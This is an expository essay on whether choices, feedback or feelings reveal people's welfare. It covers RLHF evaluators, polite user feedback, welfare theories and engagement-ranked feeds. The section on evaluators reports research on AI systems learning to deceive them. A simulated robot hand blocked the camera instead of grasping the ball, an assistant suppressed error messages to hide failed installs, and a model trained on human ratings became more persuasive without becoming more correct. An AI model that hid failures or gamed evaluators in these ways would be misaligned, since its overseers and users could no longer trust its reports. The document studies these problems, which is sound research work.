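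### Mistakes that leave no trace in behaviour

A machine usually can't open the boxes, so it would be useful if it could detect a person's misperceptions from her behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that in one simple case this is impossible. They model a person who repeatedly picks among options that each succeed at some fixed rate, and who learns from the results. She sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds at rate μ then seems to her to succeed at rate

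ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

A woman has a headache remedy that works 40 per cent of the time. She always notices when it works, but half the times it fails, she thinks it helped anyway. To her, it seems to work 70 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). She will take it exactly as often as a person with accurate perception would take a remedy that really worked 70 per cent of the time. A machine that observes only which remedy each person takes can't tell the two people apart, no matter how many of their choices it observes.

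The proof assumes the machine does not know how well the remedies work. A machine with the results of a clinical trial could detect that she relies on this remedy more than its real success rate justifies.

Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which the more a person believes in an option, the more of its failures she overlooks. She may stay with a worse option forever. The machine could test her by making the option fail many times in a row. A person with accurate perception would give up on it, while a biased one would keep choosing it. The test can miss a misperception that does not depend on her beliefs, and it requires a company to deliberately make things go wrong for its users.

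### Evaluators who see part of the work

The people who compare outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback can also misperceive what a system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a case from 2017 in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. Their approval taught the system to put the hand there instead of grasping the ball.

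Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when this happens. Let G(s) be the true value to the evaluator of a sequence of events s. She sees only an observation o, such as a video or a log, and B(s | o) is the probability she gives to each sequence after seeing it. Lang and colleagues assume that she compares outputs by the noisy-choice formula, using the value

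Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Standard training treats her as if she saw everything. It therefore uses this number as the true value and produces a system that maximizes the number.

In one example, an assistant is supposed to install software, and an evaluator reads a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the software doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

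In an example with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 6, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −5, because nobody knows to fix it. Half of all attempts fail. An assistant that reports errors is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4), or 1 on average, and one that hides them is worth 0.5. If the evaluator finds nothing in the log and assigns a 10 per cent probability to a hidden failure and 90 per cent to no attempt, she values the empty log at −0.5. The assistant that hides errors then seems to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5), or 2.75, so training would favour hiding them. It would favour reporting them only if she gave a hidden failure a probability above 80 per cent.

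The assistant in this example can deceive someone without planning to and without anyone wanting it to. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a system gains approval by increasing how much the evaluator overestimates it. They also describe overjustification, where a system gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, a doctoral student who sees her adviser for an hour a week might spend all of it proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Lang and colleagues compare a system that is best by the evaluator's estimate but not in fact with one that is best in fact but not by that estimate. They prove that the first must show at least one of these faults relative to the second, provided that each sequence of events always produces the same observation.

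People do make this kind of mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a language model's answers were correct, which was enough time to read an answer in full but not to check it. Training on human feedback made the model more convincing without making it better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 per cent on programming problems.

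Lang and Forré suggest treating the feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If a machine takes into account that she thought the hand was holding the ball, it can infer that she values grasping. Lang and colleagues had earlier tested a version of this method on four small simulated problems, using the evaluator's exact beliefs. The method found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the method could not infer from the evaluator's choices how she valued each case separately.

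The same difficulty would arise with an evaluator who assumes that every confident answer is correct. Her ratings would show how much she values confidence and correctness together, and no number of ratings would separate the two. Lang and Forré prove that a machine can recover her values if her beliefs about what she sees vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. But nobody has a list of the features a person cares about, and their proposal to use large AI models to get a substitute for that list is still untested.

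People can even be wrong about what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. A machine trained on those explanations would learn the opposite of what it would learn from the original choices.

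The clicks may be little more trustworthy than the explanations, because people who accept a swap so easily probably had no strong preference. Other explanations still matched the original choice, so some people remembered more than they reported. Errors like these are also hard for a company to detect. When Wu reversed one in ten labels in a training set, the model's accuracy on test comparisons fell by less than one percentage point.

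### Thanks for a failure

Users also comment on a system's work unprompted, and they are often polite about failures. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested the effect of training small language models on such comments every night. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted. A judge then accepted some of the attempts as lessons, and overnight training made the model more likely to repeat what it had done in them.

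Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, some for a simulated year. The model's work was judged by its true outcome in some simulations, by the model's own opinion in others, and by a separate small model in a third group. This small model, here called the reader, saw the user's request and reaction but never the result.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. Before training, models scored about 13 out of 100 on a test. Those that learned from true outcomes reached about 62 within a week and stayed there, while those that judged their own work improved at first and then lost most of the gain.

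Kongsilp then made the simulated users behave more like people. When the model bought nothing, about half of them gave up, sometimes with warm thanks. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, got nothing, thanked the model for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score, with 92 per cent confidence. Of the five models that learned from this version of the reader, three fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each had learned from one to three such polite failures.

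A new version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the old version. Four of the five models that learned from its readings still scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But the new version also rejected more genuine approval, so these four learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for models that learned from true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their lessons were correct, and Kongsilp does not know why.

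In WebShop, the users knew that the model had failed, and the reader mistook their politeness for approval. A different error occurred in Kongsilp's other test, τ²-bench, where the model worked in customer service, changing flights and orders in a database that the customer couldn't see. One customer asked it to cancel all her upcoming flights. It didn't complete the task, but she told it that everything was perfect. The reader correctly judged that she was satisfied, but she mistakenly believed that all her flights had been cancelled. In 80 per cent of the conversations that the reader accepted as lessons, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it.

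That figure partly reflects how often these models failed. In retail tasks before any training, the reader found approval after 50 per cent of successes and 6 per cent of failures, so approval was evidence of success. At these rates, if a model succeeds in one task in ten, about 48 per cent of approved attempts are real successes. If it succeeds in half of them, about 89 per cent are. A more capable system could therefore learn more safely from the same customers.

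In airline tasks, approval came after 6 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, so approval was evidence that the model had failed. One likely reason is that the model should refuse some requests. A customer who gets a refund the rules forbid will be more grateful than one who is correctly refused.

Over 30 days, the larger models that learned from these reactions went from completing 23 per cent of the test tasks to completing 4 per cent. Those that learned from true outcomes also got worse, ending at 13 per cent, and with three runs of each kind, the gap between the two could be due to chance. The difference was clear only for airline tasks, where the models that learned from reactions ended at 2 per cent and those that learned from true outcomes ended at 35 per cent.

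Across 97 two-week runs in WebShop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Leaving out the models that learned from true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61.

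The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 models that learned from a reader, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven ended at 3 or below, and none of the other 13 did. This is good evidence that early failures caused the collapses, at least in this shop. But the models learned little there beyond completing a purchase, and those that collapsed had mostly stopped buying. A model might be harder to ruin in one night on a task with more to learn.

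None of the experiments involved real users. Kongsilp wrote the WebShop users' behaviour, and an AI model played the customers in τ²-bench. The stricter reader's instructions included an example almost identical to a give-up that the earlier version had misread, so WebShop was not an independent test of it. The work is a preprint by one author, and larger models may behave differently. The experiments show that learning from polite or uninformed users can ruin a small model, but not how often this would happen with real customers.

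### What a purchase shows

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do instead of what they say, because "Actions carry no courtesy". The customer who wanted loafers would have bought nothing, however warmly she thanked the model. A later return or cancellation could also reveal a failure she hadn't noticed at the time. Kongsilp has not tested this and acknowledges that behaviour is also a biased signal.

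People sometimes act out of courtesy. A guest may take a second helping of a dish he dislikes because the cook is watching. But an online shopper has no one like the cook watching, and Kongsilp is probably right that politeness influences online purchases much less than it influences messages.

Purchases don't solve the problem in τ²-bench, however, where the customers didn't know what they had got. Suppose half of all kettles of one model have a switch that will fail after six months. Buyers can't tell the good kettles from the bad, so they buy both equally often, and a purchase leaves the probability that a kettle is faulty at 50 per cent. The purchase shows only that the buyer wanted a working kettle and expected to get one. If 60 per cent of people with a faulty kettle return it within a year, and 5 per cent of the others do, a return raises the probability of a fault to about 92 per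 cent. A kettle not returned within a year still has about a 30 per cent chance of being faulty.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied purchases like this with chatbots that advised shoppers. They trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model supplied the training ratings. In a similar comparison, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

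They then tried both chatbots on 200 people, who had to buy something that met a given requirement but couldn't see the products' features. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
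| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, judged by returns | 64% | 23% |

Liang and colleagues scored an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable one as up to 1, depending on its price. An average of −0.16 therefore means that at least 16 per cent of decisions were unsuitable purchases. All of those purchases were voluntary, and a machine trained on sales would have counted them as successes.

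The immediate ratings were just as misleading, since they hardly differed between the two chatbots. Once people knew what they had bought, both their ratings and their returns revealed the problem, so the information corrected the signal from feelings as well as from actions.

A shop that relies on returns learns only about defects that customers notice and think are worth returning the product for. A food supplement might contain too much lead without making anyone ill enough to suspect it. Customers could keep buying it and give it five stars, and the shop would learn about the lead only if somebody tested the tablets. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist.

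## What each signal assumes about welfare

Fred wanted a diamond, got cut glass and was delighted with it. Philosophers still disagree about what welfare is, and so about whether the glass was as good for him as a diamond would have been. An engineer who trains a machine on purchases or smiles has to assume something about what welfare is, even if he has never thought about it.

### What makes a life go well

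*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) describes three families of theories. According to mental state theories, people are well off to the extent that they have certain kinds of experience. The best known, hedonism, counts only pleasure and pain. According to preference satisfaction theories, people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. According to objective list theories, they are well off to the extent that they have certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, whether or not they want or enjoy them. Mixed views combine these. On one such view, a life goes well when a person enjoys things worth having.

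In the technical sense used here, a preference is satisfied when the thing a person prefers happens, even if she never finds out. Fred's preference for the diamond was therefore unsatisfied, however happy he was with the glass.

Each theory requires something different of actions and of feelings:

| If welfare consists of | Actions are good evidence when | Feelings are good evidence when |
|---|---|---|
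| Pleasant experience | People correctly predict what they will enjoy, and choose it | The recorded signs match what people feel, over the whole period that matters |
| Getting what one prefers | People know what the options are, and pick the one they prefer | People know whether they got what they preferred, and feel better when they did |
| Having certain goods | People want those goods, and know how to get them | People feel better when they have those goods than when they lack them |

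Actions are more direct evidence of welfare if a preference theory is true, and feelings are if hedonism is true. But even under hedonism, a smile can mislead because it may show politeness rather than pleasure. Under a preference theory, a request can mislead because it may not match what the person wants, as when Fred asks for the wrong box.

Many preference theorists deal with Fred's request by counting only some preferences. Fumagalli distinguishes actual preferences from informed and ideal ones. People form informed preferences with accurate information and some thought, while ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning ability. Fred actually prefers box A, but he would prefer box B if he were informed. Fumagalli defends counting informed preferences. Critics of counting ideal preferences object that a fully informed Fred might be so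 unlike the real one that his wishes would have little to do with the real Fred's good.

A machine can't read informed preferences directly from choices, because it has to work out what people would choose if they knew more. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who try something similar for treating people as though each contained a rational agent with consistent preferences. Someone who orders salad when the menu lists calories and a burger when it doesn't may have no settled preference for the machine to find.

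### Evidence without a theory

Perhaps a designer doesn't need to know what welfare is. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is good evidence of the temperature, although temperature isn't a height. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, treat preferences in the same way. They deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, but argue that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them under the right circumstances. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out Daniel Hausman's conditions for taking a choice as evidence:

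1. The person has true beliefs about which alternatives are available.
2. She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
3. Her choice is aimed at her own welfare.

Someone who drinks from a glass without knowing that it contains arsenic has not chosen to die. Hersch also describes a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for her but continues out of weakness of will, and a hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger. The last two choices fail the third condition, for different reasons.

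The three conditions are harder to meet together than separately. If each held in 90 per cent of choices, independently of the others, all three would hold in only about 73 per cent.

Checking the second and third conditions requires some idea of what is good for people, which the designer hoped to do without. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. Hersch points out that where everyone already agrees about what is good, nobody needs to look at choices. He suggests using the agreed cases to find out when people choose well, and then trusting their choices in similar cases where the answer is unknown. For example, if a customer reliably avoids spoiled food and dangerous toys, a machine could trust her choice between cotton and polyester school uniforms. It would have much less reason to trust her choice of a thirty-year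 mortgage, because her judgement has not been tested on similar decisions.

Hersch mainly objects that the same reasoning supports other kinds of evidence. People often know how they feel, say so honestly, and feel better when their lives improve, so their reports can pass a similar test. Hausman's conditions don't show which evidence to believe when choices and reports disagree, as they did when people demanded $100 to leave Facebook and then felt slightly better without it.

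In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) gives separate reasons for favoring preferences over happiness. He argues that happiness is ambiguous and that there are serious objections to identifying it with welfare. The ambiguity is a problem for a machine, but the objections are weaker if happiness is only evidence of welfare, which is all he claims for preferences. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) concludes that more work is needed to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or the best available.

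### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone inside it might believe she was writing a great novel and making close friends while she floated in a tank. If hedonism is true, her life could be excellent, but many philosophers think it would not be. A preference theorist can explain why, since she wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one.

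If those philosophers are right, feelings are poor evidence of welfare, because even a perfect record of hers would show only bliss. Her choices are more informative, but only before she enters, when a refusal would be evidence that she cares about more than experience. Once inside, she doesn't know that anything is missing, so she never asks to leave. A learning system that counted her continued use as approval would record her as satisfied.

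A hedonist can reply that people may refuse because they distrust the equipment or are attached to their present lives, so their refusal isn't good evidence about welfare. This is a fair objection to relying on what people say they would do in such a strange situation.

A more ordinary case raises the same problem. A lonely man writes every day to a friend he met online. The friend is a swindler who hasn't yet asked for money. The man enjoys the letters and freely chooses to answer them, so both signals are favourable, but he wanted a friend who cared about him and doesn't have one.

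### Learning to want less

People sometimes adjust their wants to what they can get, and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Suppose a woman grew up in a village that sent only boys to school. At thirty she turns down a free evening class and says she is content with her life. Her actions and feelings agree, so a machine that compared them would not detect a problem.

An objective list theorist would say that she lacks education, which is good for her whether or not she wants it. An informed-preference theorist would ask what she would choose if she knew what the class was like. One way to find out is to let her try it for a month, since people's valuations of Facebook changed after they had tried living without it. But a month may not be enough to change her view of school after thirty years of being told that it was for boys.

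The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A man loses the use of his legs, takes up wheelchair basketball and comes to enjoy his life as much as before. His wants have also changed to fit his circumstances, but dismissing his satisfaction for that reason would be insulting and probably wrong. One difference is that he has lived both ways and can compare them, which she has never had the chance to do. A machine would need to know their histories to detect this difference, because their current choices and feelings would not be enough to show it.

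### Choices for other people's sake

On the simplest preference theory, a woman who prefers to give away her sandwich, and does so, is better off. The problem is that this would mean nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own welfare for someone else. Preference theorists can avoid this by counting only preferences about a person's own life, but those are hard to separate from preferences about other people. For example, a father who works nights to pay for his daughter's training wants something for her, but he also wants to be a good father, which is a preference about his own life.

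Feelings may not help much. The woman might feel proud or just hungry. If she is only hungry, a hedonist can truthfully say she is worse off, but it doesn't follow that a machine serving her should have hidden the sandwich.

Value learning is supposed to discover what people value, which includes things other than their own welfare. If a woman gives up her lunch to save a stranger's life, her choice is good evidence that she values the stranger's life above her lunch, but poor evidence of what is good for her. For choices like this, the claim that actions are more reliable than feelings is fairly convincing if the machine is meant to learn values, but much less so if it is meant to learn welfare.

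### When choosing has its own cost

Choices can also mislead when people care about the act of choosing. In an example from Bernheim and colleagues, Norma shares money with her friend only to avoid guilt. She knows her options and is trying to do what is best for herself, so she meets all three of Hausman's conditions.

Some economists estimate how making a decision affects people's welfare by watching what they do when they can avoid it. If someone is indifferent between receiving $2 and doing a decision task that reliably pays $3, these economists infer that making the decision is as bad for her as losing $1. Bernheim and colleagues prove that inferences like this depend on an assumption that the choices themselves can't test.

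Their model divides a decision into stages, such as picking a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish. The total value to the person is

V = u(x) + π₁ + π₂ + … + π_J

Here u(x) is the value to her of the final item x if somebody assigned it to her without her choosing. Each π is the good or bad feeling that comes from choosing at one of the J stages, and a stage with only one option adds nothing. To know whether assigning her an item would make her better off, a machine needs u. But Bernheim and colleagues show that any other u fits her choices equally well, as long as the feelings π change to match.

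With invented numbers, two accounts of Norma could look like this:

| | She would feel guilty | She doesn't want all the money |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody assigns an equal split | 5 | 5 |
| Somebody assigns her everything | 10 | 2 |
| She chooses to keep everything | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 |
| She hands the decision to somebody who will give her everything | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 |

An equal split that she chooses herself is also worth 5 on both accounts. In either case, she shares the money and declines to hand over the decision. But a machine that gave her all the money would make her much better off on the first account and worse off on the second. This problem arises even though she makes no mistakes, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allowed any pattern of mistakes.

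A researcher can recover u by assuming that the earliest choice brings no feelings of its own. Adding an earlier choice doesn't test this assumption, because that choice might bring feelings too. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological reason to believe the assumption. If choosing a dish can make someone anxious or proud, choosing the restaurant can too.

Bernheim and colleagues point out that nobody can choose to have no autonomy, because making that choice is itself an exercise of autonomy. People's choices therefore can't reveal how they would feel about somebody else restricting their options without asking, as a machine that makes decisions on their behalf might.

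Self-reports avoid this problem, because Norma could say how she felt after each division, and her answers would reflect both the money and the guilt. But she has many feelings, and the question affects how she combines them. Bernheim and colleagues give the example of Norman, who scores 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher numbers mean that he feels better. Asked how happy he is, he says 4, which gives hunger twice the weight of fatigue. Asked how satisfied he is, he says 5, which reverses the weights. His feelings don't determine which question is the right one to ask, yet a machine trained on his happiness would put more effort into feeding him, and one trained on his satisfaction would put more into letting him rest.

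Bernheim and colleagues' combined measure uses people's choices to weight their reported feelings. It avoids both problems if those feelings cover everything that matters to people. But it assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states, and Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes anything a person will never know about. The measure would therefore rate life in Nozick's experience machine by how it felt.

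### What should a machine learn?

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. They object that using preferences this way relies on a questionable assumption from economics, that each person's values are fixed and fit on a single scale.

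These percentages are rough. Smart and colleagues selected papers that cite four influential works, at least three of which are about training systems on human preferences or feedback, so a high figure for preferences was likely. The readers also disagreed fairly often. Smart and colleagues report about 85 per cent agreement overall, but their rates for individual questions average about 70 per cent. A researcher can also train a system on preferences without believing that preferences are all that matters, just as Hausman uses them as evidence. Still, the survey suggests that many researchers adopt preferences without arguing for them.

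*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that people's behaviour approximately maximises expected utility, that a utility or reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. The last point matters most here. Suppose someone picks one draft of a letter over another. Her choice doesn't show whether she found that draft kinder or more honest, and a machine would need that information to write her next letter. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

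Gabriel objects to revealed preferences on moral grounds, because people sometimes choose things that harm themselves or others, and people with few opportunities may learn to want little. He looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. He also separates a minimal aim, which is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, from more ambitious ones. Choices may be good enough for the minimal aim, since a machine can learn from people's behaviour that they avoid poison without having a theory of welfare.

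People's choices also reflect both what they want and their beliefs about how to get it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often combine the two. Someone who wants a secure old age might approve whenever a machine adds to her savings. If the machine learned to value the savings themselves, it might keep her from spending them when she was old.

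Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, wants to examine what underlies preferences instead of treating them as black boxes. In one of his examples, three-year-olds point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and they receive the treats from the other tray. Many point at the five, although they understand the rule. A machine that learned only from the pointing would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

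He starts from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the total reward a learner can expect from then on. He suggests that human values are concepts covering situations in which a person was rewarded, and that the brain stores their value partly as good or bad feelings attached to those concepts. Someone assaulted on a particular street may later feel afraid just thinking about walking there. A machine could learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to her concepts, and use both to predict how she would rank new outcomes.

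People can want things without liking them, so Sotala has to choose between wanting and liking. He chooses liking because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also suggests that the machine check its plans against the map, so that it would not rewrite someone's brain to please her if she would disapprove of the change.

In one of Sotala's examples, a person who is afraid of snakes becomes anxious about zoos, and then about any invitation that might lead to a visit. Sotala presents this as evidence that feelings spread from one concept to another, as learned values should. But the same person may badly want to take his children to the zoo, and a machine that treated his anxiety as a value would help him stay away. Sotala admits that his account doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, such as an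 addict's desire to stop wanting a drug.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin proposes that a life that scored very highly on any suitable target should be good for the person living it. He applies this test to the human reward function, meaning a person's innate tendency to treat things such as food, company and injury as good or bad when learning. People have to learn to value ice cream and books, so this function seems more fundamental than their other values.

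A life high in this kind of reward would probably include good food, real relationships and little pain. It might also include knowledge and achievement, since Butlin cites psychologists and computer scientists who think that people find learning itself rewarding. But the brain generates its own reward signals, so stimulating it directly might also produce high reward. Life in an experience machine might too, if pleasure is the same as reward. Butlin adds that people may have several reward functions, or none, because the theory of reinforcement learning may not describe human minds well.

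### Who decides?

All these proposals give other people a large say in what is good for a person. Someone has to write the list of objective goods, word the question about happiness or decide which choices were mistakes. The best argument for learning from choices is that it leaves people in charge of their own lives. Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, notes that by equating welfare with preference satisfaction, economists could let individuals determine what makes their own lives better or worse. He adds that the findings of behavioural economics undermine this deference.

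*Why Satisfy Preferences?* (Hausman, 2012) argues that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are poor evidence of welfare. A defender of choice can disagree without claiming that people choose well. Suppose a climber sets out for a summit, and a machine correctly predicts that she will be cold, frightened and sorry she went. If the machine locks her door, she may have a nicer week, but it has taken away a decision that she has a right to make however the climb turns out.

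People do seem to value this authority. When Bernheim and colleagues surveyed people about measures such as regular reminders about important decisions and higher penalties for early retirement withdrawals, respondents expected to feel better and benefit more if taking part was voluntary. These were predictions, but they suggest that people object less to help with self-control than to having it forced on them.

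The argument from authority supports learning from decisions, though, and much of what people do isn't a decision. The party guest who asks his host to take the crisps away is exercising authority over his own life, but he isn't when he eats them absent-mindedly, even though his eating better predicts what he will do if the bowl stays. Similarly, a company that wanted to respect its users' authority would give more weight to one limit a user deliberately set than to a thousand clicks past it.

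## Ranking feeds by engagement or by satisfaction

Social media companies use recommender systems to choose and order the posts or videos each user sees. These systems rank items largely by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, viewing time and other use that an item is likely to get. Probably no other systems have learned from voluntary actions on this scale for so long.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sets out what 18 specialists, many from seven large platforms, agreed on at a day-long workshop. A typical ranking program predicts how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply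 scores 0.30. A post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.45, so it ranks higher in the feed, even though the user is much less likely to like it.

Ranking by engagement gets people to use a product more. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over the next three months. But time spent may be a poor measure of what a feed does for its users. Under revealed preference, the drop means that these users lost something they wanted, yet people whom researchers paid to leave Facebook felt slightly better without it.

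### How a longer session can be worse

The model that Kleinberg and colleagues use to explain long but unrewarding sessions divides a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treats the reflective part's preferences as what she really wants. It needs four numbers:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive part, in which case she goes on to the next item without deciding to.
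- q is the probability, after each item, that her reflective part would still gain from another one.
- v is the average value of an item to her while she is still gaining.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.

While she is still gaining, each item gives her a net v − W, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, each further item gives her nothing and costs her W. She would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to catch her impulsive part, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. So

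expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user would like to see ten items on average, and the platform gradually makes its content harder to put down:

| p | Expected items per session | Expected net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19, if she opens the app | −4 |

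Her reflective part decides whether to open the app, and it can foresee what will happen. At p = 0.9 she therefore stays away, and her session length drops to zero. A company that observed only session lengths would see them rise steadily until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can change only p, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves her with a net utility of zero. In this example, that value is 5/6, at which she sees 15 items and would have been just as well off doing something else.

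The company can't detect the problem from session lengths alone, because better content would lengthen them too. If p stayed at 0 and q rose from 0.9 to 0.93, sessions would also grow from 10 items to about 14, but her net utility would rise from 5 to about 7.

### When engagement is a good guide

If content never appealed to the user's impulsive side, she would leave as soon as she stopped benefiting, and longer sessions would often mean that she was better off. But a longer session could still be worse for her than a shorter one. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap would rather watch one clear video than an hour-long series with the same instructions. When p = 0, the user views ten items and gets a net utility of 5 from content with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. She views twenty items but gets a net utility of only 4 from content with v = 1.2 and q = 0.95, which a company that maximised engagement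 would choose.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways for the most engaging content to fall short of the best content. Either it has a higher p, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. Engagement is therefore a good guide when p is close to zero and all the available content has roughly the same value. If p never exceeds α, and the average value of content always lies within β of some value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

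2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the expected session length with the content that would be best for her. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 1.5 and T at 10, the limit is about 1.1. Nearly all of this comes from the small differences in value, so a platform that removed everything compulsive could still waste people's time.

It could also remove too much, because things that are hard to put down are often enjoyable. Suppose each increase in p raises v by the same amount, so that v = 1.5 + p. The user is then best off when p is about 0.68, where she sees about 12 items and has a net utility of 9.7, compared with 5 at p = 0. But sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.93, where she sees 24 items and her net utility is zero. A company that kept raising p to increase engagement would help her at first and then eliminate all the benefit.

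A company could learn more about p by interrupting people. If the feed suggests a break, a user who is still benefiting from it will probably carry on, while one who stays only on impulse gets an opportunity to leave. If many people leave at that point, p is probably high. Some design choices raise p without changing the content. Autoplay removes a moment when the user might decide to stop, and a page of suggested videos gives her impulsive part more to react to. If each thumbnail has a 10 per cent chance of triggering that impulse, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is about 65 per cent.

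Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit the model to data from real users. Its most doubtful assumption may be that people foresee how a session will go. The deactivation trials suggest that some people misjudge what life without Facebook would be like, and a user with similarly poor foresight might keep opening the app at p = 0.9. She would lose 4 each time, but the company would see only its longest sessions yet, not her loss.

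### What Twitter's ranking promoted

To find out whether people want what an engagement ranking selects, researchers have to ask them about particular posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made the person feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

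The chronological set matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts may want an angry feed. By comparing the ranked tweets with the newest ones, Milli and colleagues could measure how much anger the ranking added.

They found that it added a good deal. The table gives the differences between the ranked and the chronological tweets in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
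|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents and slightly better about their own side.

Overall, users said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than those in chronological order, so the result doesn't show that engagement is worthless as evidence. But the ranking did worse than chronological order on politics, where it promoted tweets that people said they would rather not see. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so for political tweets at least, the feed people used more was not the one they said they preferred.

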